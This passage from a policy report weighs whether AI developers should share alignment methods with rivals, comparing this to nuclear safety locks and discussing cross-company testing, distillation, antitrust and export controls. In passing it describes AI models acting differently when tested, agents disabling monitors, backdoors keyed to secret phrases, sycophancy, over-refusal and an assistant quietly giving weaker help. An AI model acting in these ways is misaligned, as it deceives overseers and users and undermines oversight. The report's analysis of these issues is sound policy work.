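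If the leader's engineers helped fix a rival's training run, the rival might have more to hide than the leader, because the engineers would need to see its model, data and failures. Explaining a late PAL, by contrast, would have exposed American weapons. The approach that worked in Russia might help. The rival could describe its problem in general terms, and the leader could say which solutions had already failed. Even this would improve the rival's capabilities a little, since it would save the rival some wasted experiments.

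Rival companies would probably find this easier than rival states. Their researchers publish in the same places and often change employers, so they already share much of the tacit knowledge that American and Chinese nuclear scientists lacked. A secret military programme would have fewer such contacts and is also the recipient most likely to worry the leading developer.

RAND concludes from the nuclear record that American and Chinese AI experts should get to know one another before they need to cooperate. It thinks non-technical subjects such as incident reporting are the safer choice. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so the United States might learn something too. This is a sensible first step, but the Chinese nuclear exchange started in much the same way. Hecker's laboratory hoped that work on safe subjects would build enough trust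 to discuss weapons safety, and the exchange ended before it got that far. Also, the engineers who would have to make an alignment method work may never attend meetings about incident reports.

### How a rival could check the method

A rival might suspect that an alignment method contains a backdoor, or that the leader is recommending something expensive to slow it down. It could take several precautions:

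- ask for the design and build its own version, instead of accepting a trained model or a sealed monitoring tool;
- read the training data, which is practical if there are only a few thousand examples;
- train two copies of a small model, one with the method and one without, and compare them on tests the leader has never seen;
- have a separate team search for inputs that trigger unwanted behaviour;
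- find out whether the leader uses the same method on its own most important systems.

These checks should catch a method that is useless or badly harms performance. They are less likely to catch a flaw that appears only in response to a secret phrase, or only in much more capable models. Alignment researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system is safe, whereas cryptographers can at least agree on what counts as breaking a cipher. A cautious rival might therefore adopt the leader's ideas but refuse its software.

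The leader may also want to check whether the rival is using the method. American and Russian scientists faced a similar problem when they wanted to confirm facts about warheads without exposing their design. A warhead's radiation can reveal the age, mass and composition of its plutonium, so the scientists developed an "information barrier", a shielded system that took the measurements and displayed only a yes or no answer to questions agreed in advance, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium. They demonstrated it in 2000, but the two governments never used it to enforce an agreement. An AI test could report only a pass or fail in the same way, but an AI model, unlike plutonium, can sometimes behave differently because it is being tested.

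### Whether the rival would pay the alignment tax

Even a trusted safety measure may go unused. The US military resisted PALs for years. It accepted them partly because they would let it spread its weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them. Officials worried about giving PALs to Pakistan for the same reason. When two NATO allies fought in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many American weapons stationed abroad still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

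A better-known story is that the launch code at American missile silos was once 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that the story confuses permissive action links (PALs) with a different kind of control. If the story is true, though, it shows how easily people can defeat a safeguard they have installed because it is inconvenient.

This suggests that a rival will accept the alignment tax most readily for methods that also let it do more with its systems, which are the methods with the greatest potential for misuse. For other methods, the leader may have to persuade the rival that the danger is real, and contact between experts can help. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem. They took it more seriously after several visits and workshops, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China and the United States improved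 security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes that cooperation eventually made all of China's nuclear sites more secure, although the Americans could no longer observe the military ones directly after 1999.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All the countries in Ding's cases already had nuclear weapons, so a PAL could affect how they stored and deployed them but not whether they built any. An AI rival may not yet have a powerful system, and receiving the alignment method could persuade it to build one. The nuclear record therefore provides little evidence about one of the main risks of sharing.

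A PAL also has to guard only against unauthorised people, because a nuclear weapon does not act by itself. An alignment method has to work on a system that may recognise tests, find ways round its restrictions or change as its developers train it further. In this respect a PAL is more like a password on a model's weights, which helps protect them from theft but does nothing to make the model obey.

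Engineers also had good reason to believe that their nuclear safety devices worked. To prevent accidental detonation, American designers fitted two separate barriers, each with no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. Nobody can make such a calculation with much confidence for an AI system, because two safeguards may share a weakness. If one monitor misses one harmful action in a thousand, and a second monitor built on a similar model misses half of those, the combined failure rate is one in two thousand. Nuclear safety devices had faults too, but engineers could inspect them. Much of the American submarine fleet once carried warheads with a safety wire that had to be pulled out before detonation and tended to break in the process, a fault that engineers could find by taking a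 warhead apart.

Finally, software costs almost nothing to copy. The United States needed years to fit PALs to its own weapons, whereas a developer could apply a new training method to its next model within weeks. This makes sharing cheaper but also much harder to limit. The United States could help the Soviet Union in the 1960s and still refuse China 20 years later, but an alignment method given to one rival could reach every other developer through a single leak. The leaked files would not contain the tacit knowledge, so developers furthest from the original experts would be most likely to use the method badly.

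## What AI developers share and withhold now

As of December 2026, the leading AI developers publish a lot of alignment research, occasionally test one another's models, and warn one another about some threats. They are much more guarded about the details of how they train their models and about anything that could speed up a competitor's research.

| Material | Who receives it | Main worry about sharing it |
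|---|---|---|
| Alignment papers and testing tools | Everyone | Helping competitors or attackers |
| Results of tests on a competitor's released models | The competitor, then everyone | Breaking competition law |
| Warnings about threats | Members of an industry body | Breaking competition law |
| Figures on how capable a company's models are | Everyone, if the company chooses | Intensifying the race |
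| Evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's research | A few outside reviewers | Speeding up competitors |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | Almost nobody outside the company | Theft, misuse and lost business |

### Papers and open tools

When developers publish their alignment methods, every rival can read them, friendly or hostile. OpenAI published the steps it used to train InstructGPT, and Anthropic published its constitutional AI method. The code for Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers is also public.

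Companies also release software for checking models. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one AI model to act out situations that might lead another to misbehave, and a third to score the transcripts. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope helps researchers study the internal workings of the company's open-weight Gemma models. A rival can check Petri's code for a backdoor, then run it on a secret model without telling Anthropic the results. This avoids much of the suspicion that made nuclear safety devices hard to share.

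But a rival that finds a problem this way still has to fix it, usually without the leader's data or practical experience.

### Tests of a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes.

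Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with simulated misuse, such as making biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

By exchanging findings, each company learned where its models failed by a competitor's standards, without having to disclose its training methods. The exercise also gave each company some protection against fooling itself, because a competitor has little commercial reason to go easy on its models, though it may have a reason to be harsh. Such protection was one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting outsiders to work on safety.

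The tests covered only publicly available models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, cites an argument that competition law may discourage companies from testing each other's unreleased systems. Companies also have a commercial reason to object, since the tester would learn what its competitor was about to launch. The lack of testing before release is a serious gap because a company can use a powerful model internally before releasing it, and a test would be most useful while there was still time to retrain the model.

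### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about risks. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company is a member. Small companies may have the most to learn from these exchanges, because they have fewer safety staff.

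Even the forum's members withhold information from each other. Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese developers had been copying their models through large-scale distillation. Each company sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own systems. If companies compared suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of behaviour, they could spot a customer collecting answers from several of them at once. But Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, testified that competition law had made its members wary of even discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed how to stop it at all.

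Meserole estimated that American models once had a lead of 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut it to between four and six. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. According to Just Security, a copied model does not reliably inherit the original's built-in safeguards. Distillation therefore gives a rival much of the leader's capability but possibly not its safety work, which is almost the opposite of what *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends.

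A rival that already has a powerful model has more use for the leader's alignment methods than a rival still years away from having one. Sharing those methods would also do less to help create a powerful model. This strengthens the case for sharing, at least for methods that prevent loss of control. It does less to strengthen the case for sharing methods that train models to refuse requests, because many copied models have open weights, which makes refusals easy to remove.

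### A standards body run by the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. Claims Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared the talks to cooperation between airlines.

The talks concerned a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected the industry to provide most of the money, since the organisation would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

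The companies wanted federal oversight at first. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. There was no news of a launch by early December.

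The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. These standards are mostly what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so they would reveal little about how to align a model. The companies have not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

It could still make private sharing easier. A certified auditor might see the weaknesses of several companies' models and tell each company how to fix its own, without revealing which competitor had the same fault. Incident reports would spread knowledge of failures even if the fixes stayed secret. Whether this happens depends on rules the companies have not yet published, and on whether developers outside the founding three can join on fair terms.

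### Figures on capability

A developer can also share how capable its models are. When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, they suggested a metric from Jakub Pachocki called *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely options.

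On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that both companies had slowed after the incidents of 2026.

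In this unusual exchange, one company proposed a limit and a competitor answered within days with data about its own models. Two companies cannot agree on a limit without some common measure, so the figures are useful even if the measure is poor. But competitors can also use them to estimate roughly how far Anthropic has progressed. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of information usually makes teams less careful, and in Ding's model a competitor speeds up when it infers that it has fallen behind. The danger is probably smaller here, because anyone can already test the models that Anthropic has released.

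### What companies keep to themselves

Some critics accuse AI companies of "safety hoarding", which means keeping useful safety research private to gain an advantage. The accusation is hard to test because outsiders cannot tell how many papers a company decided not to publish, or why. A company may keep a result private because publishing it would help attackers or competitors, or because nobody had time to write it up.

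The redactions in METR's November assessment are more informative, since an independent group saw what Anthropic was withholding. The withheld evidence concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's worry about helping competitors is plausible. If a competitor learned that a particular way of using AI agents doubles the pace of research, it would know what to try next.

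This caution had a downside for the public, because the same evidence bears on how soon AI might start improving itself. Governments and rival developers have to trust conclusions from METR that they could check if they had the evidence. Still, letting a reviewer see the evidence and publish its own judgement is much better than showing nobody. It also shows selective sharing in practice, since the conclusions are public but very few people see the details.

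Companies can withhold help through their products as well as their papers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had limits on how much it would help people develop frontier models. Users could not see these limits at first, but Anthropic made them visible after a backlash that month.

Safety research often looks like ordinary model development. Someone testing a new alignment method has to train models, compare results and look for faults in the code. If an AI assistant openly declines to help, the researcher can use another one, but if it gives weaker help without saying so, the researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work. A hidden limit meant to slow competitors' progress on capabilities could therefore also damage the alignment research that Anthropic wants those competitors to do.

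Developers can also restrict access to a whole model, so that defenders can use a dangerous capability before potential attackers can. Anthropic first gave only trusted partners a preview of Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking, and they used it to strengthen their defences. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

### Whether safety is a cover for commercial motives

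When a developer withholds information for safety reasons, doing so nearly always helps its business too. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

The Trump administration has made a similar charge. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they could slow down together. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. If the leading companies agreed to slow down and their rules bound everyone else, smaller companies might never catch up.

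In its June essay on AI systems that design their successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An article on the legal website Lawfare stresses how unusual it is for a leading company to say it would halt work on its most lucrative products. But Anthropic would be giving up less than it might seem, because a company loses little ground if its competitors stop too. Anthropic later decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, which is better evidence that it will give something up.

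Outsiders often cannot separate the two motives, and a company may sincerely have both. A more useful question is whether a particular decision makes sense on safety grounds. Redacting a research technique that would speed up every competitor makes sense on those grounds. Withholding a method for detecting deception would be harder to defend, since the method would do little for a competitor's capabilities and could prevent an accident. An independent reviewer who sees the withheld material can make this judgement without publishing it, and can object if a company uses safety as an excuse.

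### How competition law discourages sharing

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids companies from agreeing to compete less. Judges treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They assess most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Just Security, public safety arguments tend not to succeed under this rule.

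A company that publishes an alignment method on its own has little to fear from antitrust law, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Exchanging safety findings privately is probably legal in many cases, but a company's lawyers may not be sure. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because courts could see it as competitors restricting supply.

Legal uncertainty can be enough to prevent an exchange. Suppose a researcher at one company finds a way to make AI agents disable their monitors, and suspects that a competitor's agents have the same weakness. It would be sensible to call the competitor that afternoon, but if the researcher first needs a legal review, the call may come weeks later or not at all. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution as a central reason the companies don't work together more. Getting an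 official answer in advance about whether an exchange is legal can take months, and in late 2024 the US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

OpenAI is less concerned about antitrust law. Lehane said in September that the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because discussing testing standards carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down. Still, OpenAI's position suggests that companies could already share more alignment research than they do, and that they sometimes use the law as an excuse. Just Security also lists competitive pressure and personal rivalries as obstacles, which a new law would not remove.

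#### Proposals for an exemption

Cybersecurity offers a precedent, because companies used to hesitate to warn competitors about hackers for much the same reasons. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing such warnings. That statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law, so in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. In March 2026 an article on Lawfare proposed that Congress either copy this exemption for AI or amend existing law to create "safe harbors" for safety work, conditions under which a company knows it is acting legally.

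In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which follows the cybersecurity model. The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with certain AI risks. One is that an AI system could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down, which is close to this report's definition of loss of control. The others include help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

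The bill attaches several conditions:

- The companies must act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with one of the listed risks. "Exclusive" allows no more than an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose.
- A company that receives information must use it for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they met the requirements for good faith and purpose.
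- Companies that want to delay or limit AI development together must first tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict.

The exemption would not cover fixing prices or dividing up a market. The government could also ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

These conditions work best for knowledge that is easy to separate from capability. If one company tells another how an agent disabled its monitor, the second company can repair its own monitor but gains little else. A training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its overseers is a harder case. It addresses a listed risk, but it also makes a model the recipient will sell more trustworthy, and no internal control can separate the safety benefit from the commercial one.

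A court might decide that the commercial benefit was only a side effect, but the companies would have to prove this, and a cautious lawyer could still advest against sharing. Work on hallucination would be even harder to defend, because the listed risks do not include ordinary false statements. The bill would therefore help most with sharing threat warnings and least with sharing the training methods that have the largest indirect effects on capability. That may be the right priority for anyone worried about leakage, but it leaves out some of the methods that would help a rival most.

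Senator Schiff's office (2026) calls the protection a "targeted affirmative defense" in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*. Just Security's article, written by people who had advised the sponsors on the bill, argues strongly for it. The article notes that the bill would protect small developers as well as the forum's members.

The bill's progress has been uncertain. In mid-September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source as saying it had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. Claims Journal said Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

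### Export controls

Competition law mainly affects companies that share with one another. A company that wants to share with a developer in a rival country also has to consider export controls, which limit the technology that may leave a country.

Just Security reports that the US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos and the more restricted Claude Fable for 18 days in 2026 because of worries about their abilities. The controls applied to finished models, not to alignment methods, but they give a company reason to be careful about sending a foreign developer anything that would reveal how its most advanced models work.

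American export rules generally don't cover published information, but they can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. This could matter for alignment methods that require a lot of tacit knowledge, because engineers would have to discuss unpublished details.

On 16 October, China proposed export rules with a similar exception. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and further open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through a website or app. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology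 would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Both countries therefore make it easier to share a method with the whole world than with one chosen foreign developer. Competition law tends to do the same. Suppose an American company has a method that it considers safe to give to one careful Chinese laboratory but not to everyone. If the method counts as controlled technology, a private transfer may need a government licence. Publication would make the method available to the military programmes the company wants to avoid, so the company may well keep it secret.

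A government that wanted selective sharing could license particular transfers or arrange them itself, as the United States did when it gave basic PAL designs to the Soviet Union. The American antitrust bill would not help, because it deals only with competition law and lists Chinese distillation and theft among the dangers that companies may cooperate against.

### Hostility between the laboratories

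Companies can share some alignment knowledge without a new law or agreement by going first and hoping that others follow. Anthropic's six-week delay and the publication of its capability figures could both set such an example. Shaya Zarkesh has criticised the hostility between AI laboratories because it weakens leading by example.

The criticism is convincing because a company's example influences competitors only if they believe it is sincere. A company that sees a rival's delay as a publicity exercise ahead of a share sale has no reason to delay its own model. It may also be slow to adopt a rival's alignment method if doing so looks like admitting the rival was right. Researchers can partly overcome this reluctance by reading each other's papers and changing employers. Quarrels between executives matter more for decisions that only executives can make, such as delaying a launch or letting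 a competitor test an unreleased model.
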